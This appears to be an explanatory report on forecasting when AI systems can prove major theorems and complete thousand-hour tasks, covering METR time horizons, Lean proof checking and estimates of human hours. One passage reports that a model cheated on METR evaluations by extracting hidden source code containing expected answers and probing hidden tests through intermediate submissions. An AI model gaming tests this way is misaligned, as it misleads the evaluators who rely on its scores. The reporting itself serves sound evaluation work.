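# Forecasting when AI can prove significant new theorems and carry out thousand-hour research tasks

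## What counts as a significant new theorem, and what is a thousand-hour task?

Forecasters try to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will carry out research that would take a skilled person hundreds or thousands of hours. The best-known measurements of progress towards this use tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Proving a significant new mathematical theorem is a convenient further test, because mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a proof is correct, and a computer can now check one step by step. By late 2026 AI systems had proved such theorems, alone or with mathematicians, so the forecasting question is now partly about the past. The most famous of these theorems is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that Levent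 Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved it with the company's model Claude.

Old forecasts are still hard to score because their terms can be ambiguous. Someone who predicted "a significant theorem by 2030" may have meant a result worthy of a good journal or the solution to a problem that had been open for a century, and may or may not have meant to allow help from a mathematician. The word "hours" in forecasts about long tasks is also ambiguous.

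### Dates, run times and human hours

People often confuse three quantities. The first is the calendar date when AI first becomes able to do a task, which is the quantity being forecast. The second is run time, the clock time the AI system spends working on the task. The third is human hours, the working time a skilled person would need for the same task without the AI.

An AI system's run time on a task can be much shorter than the human hours the task would take. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, gave an example in an interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year project to write the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. By de Moura's account, an AI system did the work in 11 days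 in 2026. The total run time was longer if several copies of the system ran at once. Buzzard's project would presumably have taken years of human labour.

The time spent on the Riemann proof does not establish whether it was a thousand-hour task. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Six weeks is 1,008 hours by the clock but only about 240 hours of full-time work for one person, and neither figure measures how long mathematicians would have needed without AI. The elapsed time is also uncertain. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of that week's reports, cites a description of the work as months of repeated, expert-guided effort.

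### The time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks also uses human hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which an AI system has an estimated 50% chance of success. Most of the team work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

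Suppose an AI system attempts programming tasks that people have already been timed on. It completes more than nine in ten of the tasks that took people ten minutes, three-quarters of the one-hour tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and a quarter of those that took two working days. Its 50% time horizon is therefore four hours, though METR estimates the horizon from a curve fitted to all the results. Its 80% horizon is only about 40 minutes, the length of task on which it would succeed four times in five. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps in real systems, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

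A system with a four-hour horizon succeeds, on average, on about half of the tasks that take people four hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If that pattern holds at greater lengths, an AI system with a horizon of 1,000 hours would do some thousand-hour tasks dependably and others not at all, and a forecaster could not tell from the horizon alone which group would include theorem proving.

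The length of a task in human hours also depends on who does it. METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, who were new to the project behind each task. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on real software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who knew the code. METR also averages the times of successful attempts only, which is reasonable for a well-defined programming job but would leave out much of the time behind a theorem. A sensible estimate for a theorem includes failed attempts, since a mathematician who spends two years on wrong approaches and then three months on the right one has spent 27 months on the problem.

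### How much is a thousand hours?

METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, which is a 2,000-hour year divided by twelve. The other conversions follow.

| Human hours | Full-time work for one person |
|---|---|
| 8 | one day |
| 40 | one week |
| 167 | one month |
| 1,000 | six months |
| 2,000 | one year |
| 10,000 | five years |

One 56-minute task in METR's original collection is to write a short program that converts data from one format to another. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulation about 30 times faster without losing any of its functions. The longest tasks in the collection took about 30 hours. A thousand-hour task is more like a substantial part of a doctoral thesis.

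Besides being long, a thousand-hour task must have steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. The distinction matters in mathematics because AI systems often work through problems in bulk. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, evaluated 700 open problems. A human team might well have needed thousands of hours for that, but it doesn't count as a thousand-hour task because the problems could be evaluated separately.

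### Three tests of significance

The least demanding useful test is whether a leading journal would publish the theorem. Mathematicians judge one another's work in a similar way, but a forecaster must either wait for peer review or guess its outcome.

By a stricter test, a theorem is significant if it settles a named open problem, one that mathematicians had stated in print but not solved. Such an event is easier to date. But named problems range from neglected curiosities to the central questions of a field, and a few have already been solved. Aletheia's sweep of the 700 problems helped to discover that nine had solutions in obscure papers.

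The strictest test in common use is solving a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026, the Poincaré conjecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The seven also include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

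Before it awards the prize for a solved problem, the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. In early December 2026 the institute had not decided what to do about the Riemann proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, said, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

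A theorem that passes the hardest test can still fail easier ones. Alpöge released computer code without a readable proof, and by December no journal had published a full human-readable account. Under a forecast that required journal publication, the Riemann hypothesis would not yet have counted as proved.

### Three degrees of autonomy

AI can assist with a proof. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a case from knot theory in which an AI system found a surprising connection between an algebraic and a geometric way of describing knots. Mathematicians then wrote the proof themselves.

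In a steered proof, a mathematician chooses the direction and the AI does a large share of the proving. The Riemann proof is an example. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of its techniques does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, so a steered proof can include a good deal of independent work by the AI. Published scales divide the work similarly. Even at the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI, the researcher brings the idea and a plan, reviews intermediate results and verifies that they are correct.

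AI works alone when a person does no more than pose the question. Aletheia calculated quantities called eigenweights on its own, from understanding the problem to the final calculation, and *ReasFlow* (2026) credits it with one fully autonomous research paper. OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, and most came from a single prompt, according to the press report that Torres summarises. Sometimes the AI answers a question that the person didn't pose. In August 2026 Anthropic described a result that was an unintended by-product of a request to Claude, which had not resolved the Riemann hypothesis but had found something else. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work, and describing an AI as working "alone" rarely rules out that kind of help afterwards.

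If AI assistance is enough, the event had happened by 2021, the year of the knot theory result. The answers under stricter readings, as of early December 2026, are as follows.

| Test of significance | AI alone | AI steered by a mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| A leading journal would publish it | Probably, on the strength of the October results | Yes in substance, though the Riemann proof had no journal version |
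| Settles a named open problem | Apparently yes: the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October | Yes: the Riemann hypothesis, November |
| Settles a Millennium Prize problem | Disputed: Navier–Stokes, September | Yes: the Riemann hypothesis, prize undecided |

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians regarded as a step towards proving the full one. Its proof is a good example of a significant result that falls short of solving a Millennium Prize problem. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see the hypothesis proved in his lifetime. Mathematicians disagree about whether the Navier–Stokes result answers the original question, because OpenAI's agents treated a version of the equations in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

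### What a Lean proof guarantees

Several of these answers depend on a computer to check the proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean works at two levels. A large program translates what the author wrote, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the translated proof step by step against the rules of logic. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

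If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement at the top of the file follows from the axioms. People must judge whether that statement expresses the famous problem. In a discussion among the Lean community (2025), one member recalled how quickly others had found ways to cheat a proposed system for verified proofs, and another urged the community to think seriously about how it specifies target theorems. Buzzard later reduced the matter to four questions, which Torres lists. Does the Lean version of the theorem say what mathematicians mean by it? Does Lean compile the file without errors? Is that version of the theorem what the file actually proves? And does the proof rely on a kernel bug?

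For the Riemann hypothesis, the answers were unusually clear. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Alpöge did not write it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project it was part of. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code, and a separate tool confirmed that the theorem proved was Mathlib's. One independent checker verified the whole proof in 28 minutes. Two others come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These checks cover the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a more general version, which is a separate statement and needs its own check. Many of OpenAI's October results had not gone through the stricter tests when Buzzard wrote in mid-November,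 which is why the table uses the word "apparently".

A correct Lean proof does not show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to put the argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof that used the correct factors and compiled, but the written proof was still wrong. They also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, including a bound that needs four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the closest Lean theorem. They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They also argue that faithful translation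 is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve, but the polynomial example shows the practical problem without relying on that claim.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, concludes that novelty, significance and the size of the human contribution need separate evidence. Understanding also needs separate evidence. Buzzard, who helped to verify the Riemann proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". A finished Lean file does not record the prompts, abandoned attempts or hours behind it, so readers have to use other evidence to estimate whether a theorem was thousand-hour work.

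## How can the human hours behind a theorem be estimated?

Researchers can measure how long a short, well-defined task takes by paying people to do it and timing them. They can't do this with an open problem, so any figure for the human hours behind a new theorem is an estimate, and two careful estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Timing people on benchmark tasks

METR's human testers work in the same computing environment as the AI agents. In the original procedure, according to Kwa and colleagues, METR recorded the testers' screens to catch cheating and paid them bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than other testers. In the collection that supplied most of the longer tasks, people made about 460 attempts, and 286 were successful and usable.

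Kwa and colleagues measure the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it successfully. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and they found that it predicted AI performance better. They had no usable times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those from informal test runs and similar tasks. For a few research-engineering tasks, they instead gave everyone eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of the people who used roughly all of it.

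Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts partly because many failures seemed to have little to do with the task, such as when people got bored, lacked the right expertise, or gave up early because the pay scheme rewarded moving on. But on many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so leaving out the failures probably makes those tasks look shorter than they are. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the human testers in the same way as for AI systems, counting failures, it came to about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They regard that figure as artificially low.

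People are rarely timed on tasks that take about a working day or longer. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them. Cost is presumably one reason. At $150 an hour, timing three people on one thousand-hour task would cost $450,000 and take half a year, and some of them might fail. More money wouldn't help with an open problem, because there is no successful attempt to time until someone solves it, and after that the next person can look up the answer.

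### Estimates by the people who set the problems

The easiest substitute for measured hours is to ask the person who wrote the problem how long an expert would need. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a benchmark of hundreds of original problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and put the typical time for an expert at "hours or days". People who write such problems know the answers, so they have at least some experience to base an estimate on.

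A later Epoch collection consists of problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement for it noted that AI systems had already solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that these results were hard to interpret, partly because it was unclear how hard people had tried. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that each problem in the new collection must have resisted serious attempts, which implies some minimum of human effort but not a number of hours. Specialists can often count the colleagues who have worked on a problem, since they read each other's papers and meet at the same conferences, but any estimate of how long an expert would need to solve it is mostly a guess until somebody does.

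Problems that someone has solved but not yet published avoid part of this difficulty. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes First Proof, a benchmark for which mathematicians submit statements from their current work, with proofs and comments on how hard they seemed. The contributors did the work recently, and an AI system can't find the proofs in the literature. Comments on difficulty aren't a record of hours, but contributors to a benchmark like this could keep one, including time spent on failed approaches.

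### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed attempt to reconstruct research hours comes from machine learning, where METR (2026) estimated the human work behind the NanoGPT speedrun records. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers set 82 successive records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR based its estimate on researchers' recollections and estimates made by an AI system.

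METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. The ranges below are the contributors' own.

| Record | Speed-up | Hours (range) | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | About 20 hours of exploration, mostly failed ideas |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | Tuning a published technique, at first without benefit |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | Tuning a one-line change taken from a paper |
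| 46 | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | Heavy reading and many experiments |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | Reworking an old idea |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | Trying about 30 ideas, most of which failed |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | |

That is about 14 hours of work for each 1% of speed-up. Using the low end of every range gives 11 hours, and using the high end gives 21. Both contributors told METR that they spent a lot of time on ideas that failed. Once an idea worked, finishing it was usually quick, and one late record took about ten minutes.

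METR then gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the code changes, discussions and timing logs for each record, and asked how long one experienced engineer would have needed. The instructions warned the model about hindsight and told it to allow for dead ends. Its estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by that factor, which gave about 16 hours per 1%.

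The agreement between 14 and 16 hours is weak evidence because METR used the interviews to correct the AI estimates. Six records are very few for such a correction, and METR's 95% interval for the factor, 1.07 to 2.62, would put the answer between about 11 and 26 hours. Estimates for single records were worse. The contributor behind record 46 remembered 40 hours of reading and experiments, but the resulting code change was small, and the model estimated about seven hours. An AI system that estimated the hours behind a theorem from its finished proof would probably underestimate them in the same way.

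With the correction, METR puts the whole contest at about 1,650 hours, or ten months of full-time work for one person. This estimate covers the combined effort that led to records. It leaves out the work of people who tried and never set one, and of the researchers whose published ideas the contestants borrowed. By the model's estimates, a 1% speed-up took about two hours when the contestant used a known technique and roughly eight times as long when the contestant invented one.

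METR needed the human figure to calculate what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person is above it. METR ran six AI models on the contest from record 78 onwards, spending up to $10,000 on each run. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5% and an expenditure horizon of $3,300, or 22 hours of human labour at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour.

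That result depends heavily on the estimate of human hours. METR's main calculation assumes that a 1% speed-up costs $2,500 in human labour. The horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400 if the speed-up costs $10,000 and falls to $120 if it costs $1,000, so a tenfold range in the human estimate produces a 120-fold range in the result.

Newer models may not have an expenditure horizon on some tasks. On four of the machine-learning research tasks in *TasteVal* (2026), published in October, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than human experts for less money, so the experts didn't catch up at any budget. The experts' results also varied widely. METR (2026) had noted in July that many comparisons with people stop being useful once models become very good.

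The human hours behind a theorem are harder to estimate than those behind a NanoGPT speedrun record. METR chose the speedrun partly because its progress was regular, with no single record since early 2025 contributing more than 8%. METR warns that returns on effort are much harder to estimate when progress comes as occasional breakthroughs after months of work. Progress on most famous theorems comes this way, and mathematicians have no agreed measure of how close a proof is to being finished.

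### Three ways to count one theorem's hours

Even with perfect records, people could disagree about which hours to count. Suppose a mathematician proves a conjecture after a year of full-time work. Her first nine approaches fail, and the tenth takes her five weeks from idea to finished proof. Before her, nine other mathematicians had each spent a year on the conjecture and given up.

| What one counts | Time | Human hours |
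|---|---|---|
| The successful path | Five weeks | 200 |
| The solver's whole effort | One year | 2,000 |
| Everyone's effort | Ten people for a year each | 20,000 |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The work takes 200 hours for someone who already knows which approach to use, so that figure is a fair comparison for an AI system that receives the approach from a mathematician. An AI system that receives only the statement also has to find the approach, so 2,000 hours is the better comparison. That figure also fits the definition of human hours, which includes failed attempts.

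The 20,000 hours measure the total time the field put into the problem. They are a poor measure of the task's length, because the ten mathematicians could have worked separately during the same year, and a famous problem attracts more mathematicians than an obscure one of equal difficulty. But some of the earlier work may belong in the solver's count. If a colleague's published account of a dead end helped her avoid it, she would have needed longer without that account.

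The choice between these counts can matter more than the details of the forecasting method. 20,000 hours is between six and seven doublings of 200. If AI time horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found for 2019–2025, using the higher count makes the predicted date nearly four years later.

### Hours that are missing from the record

Solving times are known only for solved problems, which are likely to be the ones that turned out to be easier. Suppose ten mathematicians each work on a different problem for up to 2,000 hours. Three succeed, after 300, 800 and 1,500 hours, and the other seven give up after 2,000. The solved problems took about 870 hours on average, but the ten mathematicians together spent 16,600 hours, or about 5,500 hours per solution. If the problems were equally hard and every hour of work had the same chance of success, 5,500 hours would be the better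 estimate of how long such a problem takes. Historical records usually contain only enough information to calculate the average for solved problems. In an earlier note on the speedrun, METR (2026) made the same point about individual ideas, since the public record contains the ones that worked and little about the rest.

Background learning is also missing. METR's timings for ordinary tasks leave out the years the testers spent learning their trade, and it seems reasonable to treat a mathematician's education the same way. It is less clear how to count learning that happens during the research. One NanoGPT contributor spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly learning the code and the submission rules. He also reported about 500 hours of thinking and chatting about ideas over the year, which METR did not include. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24-hour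 average for the six records in the table. Elsewhere METR describes what seems to be the same background thinking as "several days across a year", so the size of the omission is uncertain.

Mathematicians' reading often serves several purposes at once, and no rule determines how much of a year's reading to count toward a theorem it eventually helped prove. For example, the contributor behind record 46 was reading nearly every relevant paper for a blog post, and the record came out of that reading.

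### Is solving time a good measure of difficulty?

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in an interview that human solving time is "not a great way to think about difficulty". He gave the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where the best competitors have about an hour and a half per problem. Litt thinks that professional mathematicians would take longer over many of these problems, because they would be less motivated and would try all sorts of things, while contest problems need only a limited set of techniques. On that view, the hours depend on the solver's training and habits as well as on the problem. He also doubted that any other mathematician could prove exactly the theorems he proves, because people approach the subject so differently. If so, some theorems may have no typical expert whose hours could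 be estimated.

Litt suggested that the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be to look at the structure of the proof afterwards, but he warned that once an AI system has produced a proof, people can always decide that the problem wasn't hard. An estimate of the hours written down in advance is at least harder to revise. Another possible measure is the length of the hint that a solver needs.

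Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, argues that the time a person needs is a critical measure of a task's difficulty. He reasons that research mathematics is among the slowest things people do, and that a researcher may work on and off on one problem for decades without knowing whether the direction is right. He also points out that nobody understands well why AI models succeed when they do, so trends in measured performance are the best available guide. On the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), David Rein of METR said his team used human time because they wanted a single scale for comparing progress over many years, which separate benchmarks did not provide.

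Where people can measure human time, there is good evidence that it predicts how often AI systems succeed. It explained about 80% of the variation in success rates on the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used. The relationship doesn't hold everywhere, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most of the AI models tested. Nobody can yet apply that test to major theorems, because too few of them have reliable human times.

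Litt's objection is strongest for a single theorem, where the choice of solver could change the estimate severalfold. It is weaker for rough comparisons across many problems, and Litt made one himself. Before the major AI proofs of 2026, he said that the main obstacle to high-quality mathematical research by AI was that models could not do any task that takes a person six months, or about a thousand hours. Estimates of human hours can probably distinguish a problem that takes an afternoon from one that takes a year, but they are too imprecise to distinguish 800 hours from 1,500.

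## How is the time-horizon trend extrapolated to a thousand hours?

To estimate when AI could prove a theorem that represents 1,000 hours of human work, forecasters usually extend the trend in METR's time horizons. Kwa and colleagues first fitted this trend in 2025 by drawing a straight line through the horizons of successive AI models on a logarithmic scale. The longest tasks behind that line took people about 30 hours, so a date for 1,000 hours depends on the line staying straight far beyond the data.

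### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 shortest are single steps in a programmer's work that take one to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a script. Another 97, from HCAST, take from one minute to 30 hours. One of them, fixing an error in the input files of a molecular simulation, took people nine minutes. The other seven, from RE-Bench, are eight-hour machine-learning research tasks.

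The very short tasks allow old models to be included. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds and would have failed every task in a test made up of hour-long tasks.

A computer scores every task. Some scores are continuous, such as how much faster a program runs, and Kwa and colleagues converted these into success or failure by setting a threshold at human performance. They ran each model about eight times on each task. They also gave similar tasks less weight, so a family of nine counts only three times as much as a single unrelated task.

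### From success rates to a horizon

For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, and t is the time the task takes people. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit supplies h, the model's 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero and σ(0) is one half, so p is 50%.

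With base-2 logarithms, log h − log t is the number of doublings from the task length t to the horizon h. In the earlier example, a system with a four-hour horizon completes three-quarters of one-hour tasks. One hour is two doublings below four hours, so σ(2β) must be 0.75, which makes β about 0.55. An eight-hour task is one doubling above the horizon, and the formula gives the system a 37% chance of completing it. The chance rises to 80% for tasks of roughly 40 minutes, about two and a half doublings below the horizon. For a thousand-hour task the formula gives about 1%, but no task in the collection is long enough to check that.

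Using the logarithm of task length assumes that lengthening a task from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from 500 hours to 1,000.

### The line through the horizons

Kwa and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is one divided by the slope. They got 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

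The first and last models in the series give a rough check on the doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. That is 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days, or one every 193 days. This is a little shorter than 207 days because o3 was above the trend line.

Kwa and colleagues computed the confidence interval by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with randomly redrawn task families, tasks and runs. The interval therefore reflects chance in which tasks they used, but not the possibility that progress speeds up or slows down. They trust the slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the slope unchanged. Such an error would shift the forecast date by a fixed amount. If every horizon were ten times too high, the true trend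 would be 3.3 doublings behind, or about 23 months at one doubling every seven months.

METR fitted an exponential because, for models released from 2019 to March 2025, it matched the data much better than linear growth and better than a hyperbolic curve, on which doublings get faster. METR rejects a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, because the data showed no slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to fit one, but it also means that a ceiling just ahead would have been hard to detect from the data.

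No theory explains why the line should be straight, but Kwa and colleagues read some failed runs to see what had changed between models. In 12 of 31 failed runs, an older GPT-4 model repeated an action that had already failed. o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did so in 2 of 32, and half of its failures came from giving up too early. Better recovery from mistakes seems to account for part of the growth in horizons, though the two sets of failures aren't strictly comparable because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

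### How the doubling time has changed

Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month (167-hour) time horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Reaching a thousand hours takes another 2.6 doublings, or about a year and a half at their doubling rate, so extending their projection gives a date roughly between the end of 2029 and the end of 2032.

They already suspected that progress had sped up. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, and o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain. But the faster estimate was based on very few models.

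METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the measurements in January with 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the changes in its horizons mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress was faster than previously estimated.

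*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the January results as confirmation of the speed-up. But it expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The reasoning is presumably that a company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its whole budget only while that spending is a small part of the budget.

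The January tasks were soon too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less and that METR needed much longer ones. After METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. A test can't set a firm upper limit on a model's time horizon if the model solves some of the test's hardest problems. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

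Cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised another difficulty in June. METR (2026) said the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts, and it detected more of them than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

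METR published its next set of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks have far longer estimated human times than those in the original collection, while others are more open-ended, and models were weaker on the open-ended tasks when the work required judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

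| Results | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2024 only | 143 days | 6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR, November 2026, as Faisal reports it | Recent models | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

The November figure is slower than January's, but the tasks changed again, so it is not good evidence of a slowdown. It is clearly faster than the original seven months. Another calculation gives a similar rate. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew from 110 minutes with o3 in April 2025 to 40 hours with Astra in September 2026. That is 4.4 doublings in 505 days, or one every 114 days. At the seven-month pace, the horizon would have reached about ten hours by then.

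### Turning a doubling time into a date

The projection itself is one line of arithmetic:

date = start date + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon)

Suppose the time horizon starts at 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated the early Mythos Preview, and must reach 1,000 hours. That is a 62.5-fold increase, or about six doublings (log₂ 62.5 ≈ 6.0). Six doublings would take about 530 days at 89 days each, or three and a half years at seven months each.

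Starting from Astra's 40 hours in September 2026, the ratio is 25 and the horizon must double only 4.6 times.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours, March 2026 | From 40 hours, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | September 2027 | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| 4 months | March 2028 | March 2028 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | May 2029 |

The dates in the two columns are close because the horizon doubled about every four months between March and September. The agreement is weaker than it looks, since 16 hours was a lower limit on the older tasks and 40 hours is a rounded figure from the newer ones. Starting from 35 or 45 hours instead of 40 would move the January 2028 date by only about three weeks, but an error as large as the one METR allowed for Opus 4.6 would move it by several months.

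At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend reaches a tenfold longer task almost exactly one year later. For the mathematician in the earlier example, the extrapolated date is May 2027 if one counts only the 200 hours of the successful path, May 2028 for her whole effort of 2,000 hours, and May 2029 for everyone's 20,000.

The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. If 50% horizons remain four to six times as long as 80% horizons, an 80% horizon of 1,000 hours requires a 50% horizon of 4,000 to 6,000 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach that length between about September and November 2028.

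A first success should come much earlier. With the same four- to sixfold gap, the logistic formula gives a system with a 40-hour horizon a 4% to 8% chance on a thousand-hour task. If the formula holds for tasks this long, a company that tried such a system on a hundred suitable problems would expect to solve between four and eight of them. The chance rises to 10% once the horizon is between about 60 and 110 hours, which would happen between November 2026 and February 2027 at the current pace. Someone forecasting the first AI proof of a thousand-hour theorem should use these lower success rates rather than 50%, because one proof is enough.

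There is some evidence of early successes of this kind. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra counted 19 software tasks in METR's collection that were estimated to take more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra also noted that AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), projects that would have taken people many weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the specifications were unusually clear, but the projects were far longer than the agents' measured horizons. She concluded that agents were unlikely to be failing half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and Astra's reported horizon supports that conclusion.

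The original projection by Kwa and colleagues for a one-month horizon also looks too cautious now. Starting from 40 hours, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach one work month (167 hours) in April 2027. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, it would get there in November 2027, before the earliest date in their projected range.

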